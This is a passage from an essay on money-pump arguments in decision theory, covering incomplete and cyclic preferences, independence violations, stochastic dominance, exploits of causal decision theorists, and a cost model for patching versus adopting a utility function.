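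The agent also has to remember the options it has turned down, but not all of them. If the owner turned down both the painting and the painting less a dollar, she can forget the second, because with transitive preferences anything worse than the painting less a dollar is also worse than the painting.

### Comparing whole plans

Sami Petersen developed a more general rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). It covers trades that involve chance, so an agent can use it to prepare for a risk such as a firm closing. It also works for agents whose preferences are not transitive, as long as those preferences meet a weaker condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura.

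Bradley (2015) explains in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* why an agent's preferences might not be transitive if they have gaps. In the example, a teacher has a range of scores in maths and English for each of three students. Ann has 80–90 in maths and 60–70 in English, Bob has 56–65 and 66–75, and Carol has 75–85 and 55–65. The teacher counts one student as better at a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is better at maths and their English ranges overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equally, because each is better at one subject. But she leaves Ann and Carol unranked, because their ranges overlap in both subjects.

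Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks she may do so but doesn't have to, since she can't tell them apart in either subject. What she must not do is rank Carol above Ann or level with her. This is what Suzumura consistency requires. If ≽ means "likes at least as much as" and ≻ means "strictly prefers", then for any chain of options,

if X₁ ≽ X₂, X₂ ≽ X₃, …, Xₙ₋₁ ≽ Xₙ, it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

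In other words, the agent has no loop of weak preferences that contains a strict one. Suzumura proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a complete and transitive extension to exist, meaning a ranking without gaps that keeps all the agent's existing strict and weak preferences. The condition is necessary because a loop containing a strict preference would force the ranking to put some option above itself. It is sufficient because, without such a loop, the agent can always fill its gaps without contradicting its existing preferences.

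The painting's owner could do this by ranking the letters anywhere she likes. The cyclic agent's preferences have no extension, so it has to change a preference to meet Suzumura's condition.

Bradley also proposes a choice rule he calls strong maximality. The agent first eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another available option. It then eliminates any option it considers equal to an eliminated one, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to eliminate. If the teacher has one prize for the three students, she eliminates Bob because Ann is better, then eliminates Carol because Carol is Bob's equal, and gives the prize to Ann. Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, this procedure always leaves at least one if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent.

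Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), applies this test to plans, which specify what the agent will do at every later choice it might face. The agent picks a plan that strong maximality allows now and that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier. In effect, if two plans are both acceptable now but only one was acceptable before, the agent follows that one.

When the trader makes his first offer, the painting's owner can plan to keep the painting, to take the letters and keep them, or to take the letters and then buy the painting back for a dollar. She rules out the last plan because it would leave her a dollar worse off than keeping the painting. If she takes the letters and the trader then offers to sell the painting back, she has no preference between the letters and the painting less a dollar. She keeps the letters, which was an acceptable plan at the start, because she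 has already ruled out buying the painting back.

DSM also helps her if the trader intends to offer the painting and a dollar for the letters. She can see that one plan would get her the painting plus a dollar, so she rules out keeping the painting. Unlike the ban on swaps she doesn't strictly prefer, DSM makes her take the letters, so she has a chance to gain the dollar. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it avoids both forcing and non-forcing exploits, and he counts missing a sure gain as a non-forcing failure.

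He proves several results about agents that differ in how they plan. A myopic agent treats every choice as its last. If its preferences are Suzumura consistent and it uses strong maximality, no forcing exploit can work on it as long as the trades involve no chance, though a non-forcing exploit could still succeed. To force it into a loss, a trader would need a preference loop containing a strict preference, which Suzumura consistency rules out.

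A naive agent considers all its plans at each choice and starts on one it finds acceptable, without asking whether it will stick to it. Petersen shows that with DSM the agent never has reason to regret a plan. A plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable as the agent carries it out, and a plan that is acceptable later was acceptable at the start. The result also holds when the trades involve chance, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A coin toss meets this condition, but a person who decides what to offer by predicting the agent's later choices does not.

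A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices by backward induction. Gaps in its preferences make this difficult, because the agent can't tell which of two unranked options it will pick. It can treat each possible pick as a separate case, solve every case and compare the results. Petersen shows that strong maximality alone doesn't make this method safe, because two options may both look acceptable when compared with each other even though a third option elsewhere rules one of them out. The method is safe with DSM, even when there are chance events, whether or not those events depend on the agent's plans.

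Resolute agents choose a plan at the start and carry it out even if they later prefer something else. By definition, they never carry out a plan that looked worse at the start than another, so they avoid these losses. Petersen gives no formal proof of this.

DSM doesn't change the agent's preferences, though Petersen also considers whether following it for long enough would make an agent behave as if its gaps had disappeared. Its main drawback is the planning it requires. If an agent faces five yes-or-no offers in a row with a coin toss between each and the next, and each offer can depend on everything so far, it has 341 possible decision points and more than two billion plans. An agent with a utility function can work backwards through the 341 points and keep one number for each. An agent with gaps may have to keep several plans at each point because it can't rank them, and these multiply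 as it works back. So in a complicated series of trades, the patched agent may have to calculate more than the agent with a utility function.

### Patches for gambles

Gaps have another drawback when chance is involved. Suppose the owner judges heirlooms by beauty and sentiment, and prefers one to another only if it is better by both standards. The painting scores 3 for beauty and 0 for sentiment, the letters score 0 and 3, and a photograph album scores 1 and 1, so she has a gap between the album and each of the others. But a coin toss between the painting and the letters averages 1.5 by both standards, so she prefers the toss to the album, even though she prefers neither of its possible results to the album.

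If this seems wrong to her, she might adopt the principle, from *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, that she should prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. But the paper shows that, over a rich enough range of options, an agent that keeps its gaps must give up either this principle or the independence axiom.

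Violating independence can cost money. Suppose an agent prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Each option in the second pair gives a 25 per cent chance of getting the option with the same prize from the first pair, and otherwise nothing, so independence requires the agent to rank the two pairs the same way.

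Gustafsson describes an exploit for preferences of this kind. The agent starts with a ticket that has a 25 per cent chance of turning into an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and otherwise pays nothing, so its overall chance of $4,000 is 20 per cent. A trader will offer $3,000 for the ticket if it turns into the 80 per cent chance, unless the agent pays him a dollar now to leave. The agent knows it would accept the $3,000, so refusing to pay now amounts to taking a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. It prefers its original gamble, even after paying a dollar, so it pays. It could have kept that gamble for free by refusing both offers.

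In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a way out called resolute choice. The agent plans at the start to refuse both offers, and it keeps to the plan if the trader comes back. It saves the dollar, but one time in four it has to turn down $3,000 when it would rather accept. After one in five of those refusals, it ends up with nothing.

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that an agent can keep the dollar without choosing against its preferences. He thought that when the agent evaluates the trader's second offer, it should still count the 75 per cent risk of getting nothing that it has already borne. Accepting $3,000 then completes a gamble with a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, and refusing completes one with a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. The agent prefers the second gamble, so it refuses.

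Machina gave the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either of them outright. After the toss, the losing child points out that his mother still prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, and he demands another toss. His mother can reasonably reply that he has had his chance.

This seems right for the mother, but it is harder to apply to a whole life. An agent that counted every risk it had ever taken would need an enormous record. If it started over with each deal, it would have to decide where one deal ended and the next began, and a trader would try to persuade it that his second offer was a new deal.

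Other attitudes to risk may need patches too. Gustafsson and Adam Elga argue in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (2026) that, under very general conditions, an agent is exploitable if it dislikes or seeks out gambles whose odds it doesn't know.

### Can an agent reasonably stick to such a rule?

Gustafsson doubts that foresight or resolve can protect an agent with preferences like these from exploitation. He has shown that a trader who asks for payment first can exploit a cyclic agent even if it has foresight. For agents with gaps, he considers a more cautious kind of foresight. The agent avoids a step that might later leave it with something worse than it could have by stopping now, and could not leave it with anything better. Under this rule, the painting's owner refuses the letters in the original exploit.

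He then exploits her caution with four offers. First, she can pay a dollar to end the dealings and keep her painting. If she refuses, she can pay two dollars to do the same. If she refuses that, she can swap the painting for the letters, and if she refuses that too, she can swap the painting and a dollar for the letters. If she refuses all four offers, she keeps her painting for free. We assume her gap is wide enough that these small sums don't affect it.

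She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she might choose either the painting or the letters less a dollar. At the third, she would cautiously take the letters, since going on might leave her with the letters less a dollar and could not give her anything she prefers. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between the letters and the painting less two dollars, and she might choose either. Because refusing the first offer might cost her two dollars, she cautiously accepts it, paying a dollar to keep what she already had.

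Thornley's rule would protect her. If she had turned down the letters, she would not later take the letters less a dollar, so she could safely go on to the last offer and keep the painting. If she had refused to pay one dollar, she would not pay two. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with either the painting or the letters, and she doesn't prefer paying a dollar to either.

Gustafsson would object that the rule relies on sunk costs. At the last offer, the owner can no longer have the letters at full value. He thinks only her preferences between the remaining options should guide her, and she doesn't prefer the painting to the letters less a dollar. He makes the same objection to an agent that follows a plan unless it prefers to depart from it. If the agent has no preference either way, he can't see why departing would be irrational.

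The owner has to choose somehow, and breaking a tie by remembering what she turned down is at least as good as tossing a coin. Gustafsson accepts that an agent can follow a plan this way while looking only at the options that remain, but he denies that rationality requires it. That is enough for his argument, because if a rational agent may depart from the plan, it may also lose the dollar. But the owner will keep her money if she reliably follows her rule, whether or not rationality requires her to.

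The agent with cyclic preferences, or with the $3,000 offer in front of it, has a harder task because it must refuse something it strictly prefers. Gustafsson thinks this is plainly irrational if its preferences already include everything it cares about. A defender of resolute choice can say that the plan saves the agent's dollar. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason when the agent made the plan, but not when the $3,000 is offered. By then the dollar is safe, and refusing the money achieves nothing the agent wants.

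To avoid this conflict, the agent might change its preferences when it makes the plan, or make itself unable to depart from the plan. Gustafsson sees the first as an admission of defeat, because if the agent has to change its preferences to avoid a loss, something was wrong with the original ones. He doubts the second is possible, since people who have made a plan can usually still break it. Either response, he says, adds an option that was not in the original series of offers, and if this option costs enough, the agent will prefer being exploited by the trader.

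These objections are weaker if the aim is to stop losses cheaply. An agent that changes one preference and keeps the rest has patched itself, even if Gustafsson is right about what this implies about the old preference. A program that can rewrite its own code might be able to remove its ability to accept an offer. If it did so before the trader arrived, the trader couldn't raise the cost of the change. Gustafsson is right that the change has a cost, but one change might protect the agent against many traders.

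The agent could instead care directly about keeping to its plans or not being exploited. Some philosophers call this a second-order preference, a preference about how to act on one's other preferences. Gustafsson thinks it belongs with the agent's ordinary preferences, because those should cover everything the agent cares about. We would then have to describe outcomes in more detail, so that getting $3,000 after keeping to a plan counts as a different outcome from getting it after breaking one.

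He argues that caring about such differences for their own sake is irrational, because the plan and the lost opportunity are in the past. He also points out that if any difference could count, we could make any series of choices look consistent by describing the outcomes finely enough. But excluding everything in the past would be too strict, because Machina's mother has a good reason to care that both children had a fair chance. If we include fairness in the outcomes, though, it is no longer clear that she violates independence, and she may never have needed a patch.

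Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, describes the standard objections to money-pump arguments as ways to avoid exploitation without removing the irrationality behind it. Some philosophers have tried to rule these out with a money pump that doesn't depend on a sequence of trades over time, but Levy argues that an agent can avoid exploitation there in parallel ways. If so, an agent can avoid the loss and still have preferences that Gustafsson considers irrational. To keep avoiding the loss, the agent has to plan ahead at each choice and keep a record of the options it has passed up.

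## Which exploits does each repair block?

An agent has more reason to do this planning and record-keeping if it prevents many kinds of loss. The table compares a ban on one trade, a choice rule that applies to every trade, and a utility function that the agent uses to calculate expected utilities.

| Weakness | Ban on one trade | General choice rule | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cycles | Blocks that trade only | Blocks exploits only if the agent overrides a strict preference | Blocks all |
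| Gaps | Blocks that trade only | Blocks all that the agent can foresee | Blocks all |
| Independence violations | Blocks that trade only | Blocks all if the agent keeps to its plans or counts past risks | Blocks all |
| Continuity violations | No sure loss to block | No sure loss to block | No sure loss to block, but the agent stops paying to avoid tiny risks |
| Incoherent probabilities | Blocks that bet only | Blocks sure losses if the agent checks all its bets together | Blocks them only if the agent also corrects its probabilities |
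| Better-informed or stronger parties | Blocks some | Blocks few | Blocks few |

### Gaps and cycles

Suppose the painting's owner bans only one swap, giving up the letters and a dollar for the painting. A trader can still offer her a photograph album for the letters, and then the painting for the album and a dollar. If she has gaps between all three heirlooms, she may accept both offers. She would then lose a dollar without making the banned swap.

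Thornley's rule forbids taking anything worse than an option already turned down. She turned down the painting at the start, so the rule stops her at the last step by either route. The route makes no difference under Petersen's rule, DSM, either. Any series of trades that costs her a dollar for nothing carries out a plan worse than another she had, and under DSM she never follows such a plan. So if she knows what offers might come, DSM blocks every exploit that depends on gaps in her preferences, however many trades it involves.

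Neither rule works as well for the cyclic agent, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the standard exploit works only on an agent that treats each choice as its last, and suggests looking at the full series of choices instead. But when the cyclic agent looks at the whole three-cent scheme, it finds four plans, and it prefers some other plan to each of them:

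- Keep C. It would rather have B and be a cent poorer.
- Stop at B, a cent poorer. It would rather have A and be two cents poorer.
- Stop at A, two cents poorer. It would rather have kept C.
- Go all the way round to C, three cents poorer. It would rather have kept C.

An agent following DSM first rules out every plan that is worse than another, so in this cycle it has no plans left. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* avoids this problem by assuming Suzumura consistency, which excludes strict cycles. The cycle would do no harm if the agent could also get something it preferred to A, B and C, because it would take that instead.

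Thornley's rule works better against the trader who asks for a cent to go away. Suppose the agent refuses to pay and then refuses A. The rule forbids it to take B at the last offer, because it has turned down A and prefers A to B, so it expects to end up with C. It prefers C to both A and C less a cent, so it keeps its cent. But this works only because the agent is prepared to refuse B even though it strictly prefers B to C.

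Whatever choice rule the agent uses, if it is offered its pick of A, B and C, it will choose something when it would have preferred another of the options. Adopting a utility function solves this only by removing or reversing at least one of the agent's preferences, so that it no longer prefers another option to the one it chose.

### Breaking independence and continuity

An agent that breaks independence can also ban a single trade. In the exploit described earlier, it held a ticket with a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and paid a dollar to stop a trader from making a later offer. If it bans such payments, the trader can offer to swap the agent's ticket for one that has a 20 per cent chance of $3,995 and comes with no later offer. The agent may well accept, although it could have kept the better ticket by refusing every offer.

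The agent can block the whole class of exploits by sticking to its original plan, as McClennen proposed, or by counting the risks it has already borne, as Machina proposed. DSM is the wrong rule for blocking these exploits because Petersen's results for gambles don't cover an agent that violates independence. He represents an agent with gaps in its preferences by a set of utility functions, each of which obeys independence, and the agent prefers one gamble to another when all of the functions rank it higher.

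Adopting a single utility function blocks the trader's exploit. If the agent values money at its face value, the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 is worth 3,200 and the certain $3,000 is worth 3,000. In the second pair of gambles, the values are 800 and 750. A more cautious agent might assign different values, but those in the second pair are always a quarter of those in the first, so the agent ranks both pairs the same way.

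Continuity is different because breaking it doesn't lead to a sure loss, only to the small payments for safety described earlier. To see where these come from, suppose an agent would rather lose its wallet than run any risk of a catastrophe, however small. If losing a penny is less bad than losing its wallet, its preferences run:

ordinary day ≻ ordinary day less a penny ≻ lost wallet ≻ ordinary day with any risk of catastrophe.

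The agent will, by transitivity, pay a penny to remove any risk of catastrophe. Bales, who takes this argument from Gustafsson, calls the result "quasi-exploitability" because the price stays the same while the risk shrinks towards zero. If the risk is one in a billion each time, the agent will spend an average of ten million dollars for each catastrophe it avoids.

The agent wastes its penny only if the catastrophe was not going to happen, whereas in a money pump it ends up worse off whatever happens.

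A trader could guarantee the agent a loss by creating the risk of catastrophe and charging a penny to remove it. He would have to impose the risk, because the agent would never agree to swap an ordinary day for one that carried it. This is extortion, and an agent with a utility function might also pay.

An ordinary utility function does limit these payments. If the agent assigns 10 to an ordinary day, 9.99 to the same day less a penny and minus a million to the catastrophe, it will pay the penny only when the risk is greater than about one in a hundred million. It could get much the same result by keeping its preferences and ignoring risks below that level. There was no exploit in this case, so neither change prevents one.

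### Gambles between things the agent cannot rank

Rules for preferential gaps are easiest to test when the result of every trade is certain. A commenter on Thornley's work asked whether a trader could make the exploit work again by offering lotteries with different odds of yielding either the letters or the painting minus a dollar.

We can check this by giving the painting's owner a set of utility functions. They all assign 10 to the painting and 9 to the painting less a dollar, but their values for the letters range from 5 to 15. Suppose she has swapped the painting for the letters, and the trader offers to exchange them for a ticket with a 90 per cent chance of the painting less a dollar and a 10 per cent chance of the letters. The ticket's expected utility is between 8.6 and 9.6, depending on the function. This is always less than the utility of the painting she turned down, so Thornley's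 rule forbids the exchange.

If the ticket instead gives an even chance of each, its value is between 7 and 12. She has a gap between this ticket and the painting, so the rule permits her to take it. Yet she could have tossed a coin at the start, kept the painting on heads, and swapped it for the letters on tails. Under every function, the coin toss is worth half a unit more than the trader's ticket, because it gives her an even chance of the letters or the painting without losing a dollar.

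Thornley's rule therefore protects her from options worse than those she knows she turned down, but she may not have thought of tossing a coin herself as an option. Petersen proves that DSM avoids dominated plans even when the outcomes are uncertain, so if she includes the coin toss among her plans, DSM rules out taking the letters and then the trader's even-chance ticket.

This answer assumes that she prefers one coin toss to the other even though she cannot rank the painting and the letters. Philosophers disagree about whether she must have this preference. They call the hard cases "opaque sweetening", because the agent knows that one gamble contains a bonus but does not know which prize it will come with.

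Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe someone with a preferential gap between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet. The law pays better, poetry is more fulfilling, and an extra dollar of salary doesn't settle the choice. The person can choose between two gambles in which the career depends on a fair coin flip.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
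| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet and $1 | Lawyer and $1 |

If the coin lands heads, the person has no preference between being a lawyer and being a poet with an extra dollar. If it lands tails, they have no preference between being a poet and being a lawyer with an extra dollar. The sweetened gamble is thus certain not to produce a result the person prefers to the other's, so under a principle called statewise maximality, the person may have no preference between the gambles.

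Stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better results, regardless of which side of the coin yields which result. Both gambles give an even chance of each career, and the sweetened one adds a dollar to each career, so the person must prefer it.

Defenders of statewise maximality can argue that someone who doesn't know how the coin landed should not prefer the sweetened gamble, because they would not prefer it if they knew. But we can't always defer to our better-informed selves in this way. Suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. You know that after seeing the coin you would think one of the bets better than not betting. As Francis and Gustafsson point out, it can still be irrational to bet.

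They think we should compare the gambles in each respect. Both give an even chance of the more fulfilling career, so the gambles are equally good in terms of fulfilment. Both also give an even chance of the better-paid career, but the sweetened gamble pays a dollar more, so it is better in one respect and no worse in the other.

Their more formal argument uses an apple, an orange and some poison. An agent that thinks an apple is better than poison in every way should not care whether it gets the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the other way round. The same goes for an orange and poison. The next step uses four gambles on a fair three-sided die.

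| Gamble | Side 1 | Side 2 | Side 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the next only by exchanging the poison with one of the fruits. If the agent can ignore any side on which two gambles give the same result, it must be indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, it is also indifferent between the first and the last, which differ only in that the apple and the orange have traded places on the first two sides. This holds even though the agent has a gap between the two fruits. Swapping the fruits between heads and tails therefore makes a coin toss neither better nor worse for the agent. If the agent swaps them in the plain gamble, the sweetened gamble is better on both heads and tails.

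A defender of statewise maximality has to reject one of the steps. Francis and Gustafsson concede that the claim about fruit and poison resembles their conclusion, but it applies only to things the agent can easily compare. Someone who rejected it would have to give up almost all reasoning of this kind. The defender's better options are to deny transitivity or that the agent can ignore sides that give the same result. An agent of Petersen's kind can do neither once it has a gap. All its utility functions give the sweetened gamble a higher expected utility, so it prefers that gamble, as stochastic dominance requires.

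The dispute affects how much the agent can lose. Suppose it has a preference gap between an apple and an orange that remains when a cent is added to either, however much fruit it already has. It holds two tickets on the same coin. Ticket A pays an orange and a cent on heads and an apple and a cent on tails. Ticket B pays an apple and a cent on heads and an orange and a cent on tails. A trader offers to replace A with a ticket that pays an apple on heads and an orange on tails, and B with a ticket that pays an orange on heads and an apple on tails. If the agent follows statewise maximality and judges each swap separately, it may accept both. Its original tickets would together have paid an apple, an orange and two cents however the coin landed, and the new ones pay only an apple and an orange.

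An agent that compares whole plans would notice that making both swaps is worse than making neither, whether the coin lands heads or tails. So even a defender of statewise maximality can avoid this exploit with a general rule, but the rule has to cover all the agent's current bets as well as its future choices.

A stricter version of the statewise principle would do more damage. Under it, the painting's owner would prefer a gamble whenever it gave a better result on some side of a die and a worse result on none. An example with three tickets shows the problem.

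| Ticket | Side 1 | Side 2 | Side 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Painting and $1 | Letters | Painting |
| 2 | Painting | Painting and $1 | Letters |
| 3 | Letters | Painting | Painting and $1 |

The first ticket beats the second on side 1, the second beats the third on side 2, and the third beats the first on side 3. She has a gap in every other comparison. She would therefore prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, even though all three give the same chances. Her preferences between heirlooms contain no cycle, but this principle creates one between gambles, and DSM can't determine which ticket she should take.

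### Incoherent probabilities

The man who gave each of two horses a 60 per cent chance of winning could refuse to bet on that race again, but he would lose money the same way on the next one. He could instead adopt a general rule against any set of bets that loses money whatever happens. To follow it, he has to add up the results of all his bets, since each looks fair by itself. If he bought one ticket last week and forgot about it, he could still buy the other today and be certain to lose money.

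Adopting a utility function won't correct an agent's probabilities if they add up to 120 per cent. The function represents how much a dollar is worth to the agent, but the agent also needs probabilities to calculate expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms take those probabilities as given, so the agent still has to correct its beliefs.

### Losing money while maximizing expected utility

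Even an agent with a utility function and coherent probabilities has to decide which probabilities to use. Causal decision theorists think it should consider only what its act would cause, while evidential decision theorists think it should also consider what the act would indicate about the world. The two theories usually recommend the same choice, but they can differ when someone has predicted what the agent will do.

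Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, use such a prediction to make a causal decision theorist lose money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. Whichever box he buys has a 25 per cent chance of containing the $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average and he loses an average of 25 cents.

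A causal decision theorist nevertheless buys a box. He can't change what the seller did yesterday, so he estimates how likely each box is to contain money without taking his own choice into account. She can't have predicted that he would buy both, so at least one box is full. The two probabilities therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is a half or more. An even chance of $3 is worth $1.50, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents.

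He loses money only on average, so he might come out ahead. To make the loss certain, the seller approaches him the day before the sale, after she has made her prediction, and offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. He predicts tomorrow's choice as he would predict the weather, and expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept the 20 cents by refusing both the offer and the boxes, but he cannot commit himself to refusing the boxes.

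A seller who predicts the buyer's choice correctly only 55 per cent of the time can still profit by putting $2.10 in each box instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least five cents but loses five and a half cents on average. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

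The buyer might toss a coin to make himself unpredictable, but causal decision theory doesn't require him to, and a seller who saw him take out a coin could empty both boxes. The buyer could also decide the day before what he will do at the sale and stick to it. This saves the 20 cents but doesn't help if the seller offers him the boxes without warning.

He could instead consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the worst of them. For each box, at least one set makes it probably empty, so he buys neither. This protects him and preserves the central principle of causal decision theory, that he should choose an act that does better whatever is already in the boxes. But he no longer maximizes expected utility with a single set of probabilities, so adopting a utility function did not spare him the need for a patch.

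An evidential decision theorist refuses to buy a box because buying it is evidence that it is empty, so this exploit doesn't work on everyone who maximizes expected utility. But a utility function is clearly not enough to prevent exploitation, and Conitzer had earlier published an exploit of evidential decision theorists in a different puzzle.

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes a case that doesn't require a predictor. In it, more than 75 per cent of smokers have a certain lesion, and more than 75 per cent of non-smokers don't. Smoking is worth $1 to someone without the lesion and costs $1 to someone with it, while not smoking is worth $0 to both. A causal decision theorist who initially thinks he probably doesn't have the lesion decides to smoke.

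Having smoked, he now thinks it more than 75 per cent likely that he has the lesion. Someone then offers him a bet that pays 50 cents if he has it and costs $1.50 if he doesn't, and he accepts because the odds favour him. If he has the lesion, he loses $1 by smoking and wins 50 cents on the bet. If he doesn't, he gains $1 by smoking and loses $1.50 on the bet. He is 50 cents worse off in both cases, and he would have lost nothing by neither smoking nor betting. If he had considered both decisions together at the start, while he still thought the lesion unlikely, he would have avoided the loss.

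An infinite series of choices can defeat an expected-utility maximizer too. In 2004, the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagined Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many pieces and letting Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden, and staying there matters more to her than any amount of apple. No single piece changes whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so she does better by taking any given piece, whatever she does about the others. If she reasons this way about every piece, she takes them all and is expelled.

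Her utilities can be perfectly coherent, but she has no way to hold herself to a plan. The problem disappears if the apple has a million pieces and Satan expels her for taking more than half a million, because she can then refuse the 500,001st piece, which would get her expelled. Bales sets infinite cases aside because he wants to model AI systems, and he thinks finite series are appropriate for that. Gustafsson, who is concerned with what rationality requires, also argues against relying on infinite money pumps.

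A more ordinary threat is a bettor with better information. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is fair, and a stranger knows that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The stranger offers a bet in which the agent wins $1.01 on tails and loses $1 on heads. The agent expects to gain half a cent but loses almost 20 cents on average. Its preferences and probabilities are coherent, but its probability for heads is wrong. It might avoid the loss by asking why the stranger wants to bet. In this case, even a crude ban on betting with strangers would protect it better than its utility function does.

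Neither a ban nor a utility function protects an agent from a robber. An agent that values its life more than its wallet will hand the wallet over, and that is still the right choice under a utility function. Bales makes the same point about nations that threaten to use military force. He adds that if an agent's preferences can't be exploited, someone determined to take advantage of it can look for another way.

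### How much more general is a utility function?

An agent could follow DSM where its preferences have gaps, stick to its plans where its preferences violate independence, and add up its bets to avoid sure losses. Together, these general rules would block most of the exploits that a utility function blocks. The agent might also be less vulnerable than a causal decision theorist to the seller with the boxes.

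A utility function is a more general repair than a choice rule because the agent doesn't have to know which weakness it has. The function removes cycles, gaps and violations of independence together. A choice rule protects the agent only if the agent has diagnosed its weakness correctly. For example, if an agent adopts DSM because it believes its preferences only have gaps, but its best options form a cycle, the rule permits none of its options.

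But an agent can check for cycles before it relies on DSM, which is far easier than finding the best way to break them. For a thousand options, a computer can go through the 499,500 comparisons and detect any cycle almost at once. The agent also has to check how it compares gambles, since the owner's three tickets formed a cycle even though the heirlooms did not. If neither check finds a problem, DSM already blocks every foreseeable exploit of the agent's gaps that a utility function would block.

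## When does waiting for the next exploit cost less than preventing it?

An agent can leave its preferences alone until someone exploits them, accept the loss, and then fix the weakness that caused it. This way it never guards against exploits that don't happen. Whether waiting costs less than adopting a utility function depends mainly on how many exploits the agent will face and how much it will lose to each before it reacts.

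### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how these quantities trade off. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose an agent will meet N exploits. It loses L to each one before it notices, and then spends c on a patch. In total, patching costs

N(L + c).

Adopting a utility function costs K at the start, for working out the numbers and giving up some existing preferences, and then r in each of T periods, for the extra calculation. The function won't block everything, as the sale of the two boxes showed, so the agent still has to suffer and patch the m exploits that remain. In total, adoption costs

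K + rT + m(L + c).

Adoption is therefore cheaper when

(N − m)(L + c) > K + rT.

Suppose each exploit loses the agent $20 (L) and each patch costs $2 (c), while adopting a utility function costs $300 (K) plus $1 a week for 100 weeks. Patching then costs $22 per exploit, and adoption costs $400 plus $22 for each exploit the function fails to prevent. The function therefore has to prevent at least 19 exploits to be cheaper than patching. If the agent meets 25 exploits and the function blocks 21 of them, patching costs $550 and adoption costs $488. If it meets only 20 and the function blocks 16, patching costs $440 and adoption still costs $488.

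These figures assume that each patch stops one exploit and has no other effect, though a badly chosen patch might create new exploits and raise N. A general rule lowers N because it stops a whole class of exploits after the first loss. Suppose the 21 exploits in the example fall into three classes, and the agent works out a general rule for $30 after one loss in each class. Those three losses and rules cost $150, and the other four exploits cost $88, for a total of $238. Following the rules also takes planning and memory. If the rules ran for all 100 weeks, following them would have to cost more than $2.50 a week before adoption became cheaper. That is possible, since planning with gaps can take more calculation than planning with a utility function.

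The agent won't know N in advance, but it can start by patching and adopt a utility function later if the exploits keep coming. Suppose the function would block every exploit. If the agent patches the first 18 exploits and then adopts the function, it spends at most $796, about twice what it would have spent if it had known N from the start. If fewer than 18 exploits come, it has spent as little as possible. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair without knowing how often she will ski. The guarantee depends on one more day's rental being cheap, so it doesn't hold if the next exploit could cost far more than $20.

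### Large losses and loss limits

The cyclic agent loses three cents per cycle, so it would have to go through 667 cycles without noticing to lose $20. If it notices after one cycle, the exploit costs it $2.03 including the patch, and a utility function would have to prevent 198 such exploits to be worth $400. When losses build up this slowly, keeping better accounts may save more than either patching preferences or adopting a utility function.

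An agent can also limit its losses without understanding them, for example by refusing to deal with any trader once it has paid them $5 and gained nothing in return. L is then $5, and adoption has to prevent at least 58 exploits to recover its cost. The limit will sometimes make the agent miss a good deal that the trader was about to offer. It must apply to single payments as well as running totals, because in the longest version of Gustafsson's scheme the cyclic agent pays more than $1,000,000 at the first step.

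Without a limit on losses, a single exploit can determine which repair is cheaper. If the agent owns $1,000 and one exploit would take all of it, the expected loss from that exploit alone exceeds $400 once its probability is above 40 per cent. The actual harm is greater, because an agent with no money can't pay for a patch or take later opportunities. The agent's history is also a poor guide to this risk, since it could lose $20 eighteen times without learning how likely it is to lose everything to one exploit.

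A utility function prevents ruin only if the ruin would have come from incoherent preferences. Suppose an agent's utility is the amount of money it has, and someone offers it even-money bets on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. To maximize expected utility, it should bet everything on heads every time. After ten bets its expected wealth is about 6.2 times what it started with, but there is a 99.4 per cent chance that it has nothing. It would bet more cautiously if its utility function gave enough extra weight to its last few dollars, but a coherent agent doesn't have to value money that way. A loss limit would protect the agent whether or not its preferences were coherent.

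### How many exploits will the agent meet?

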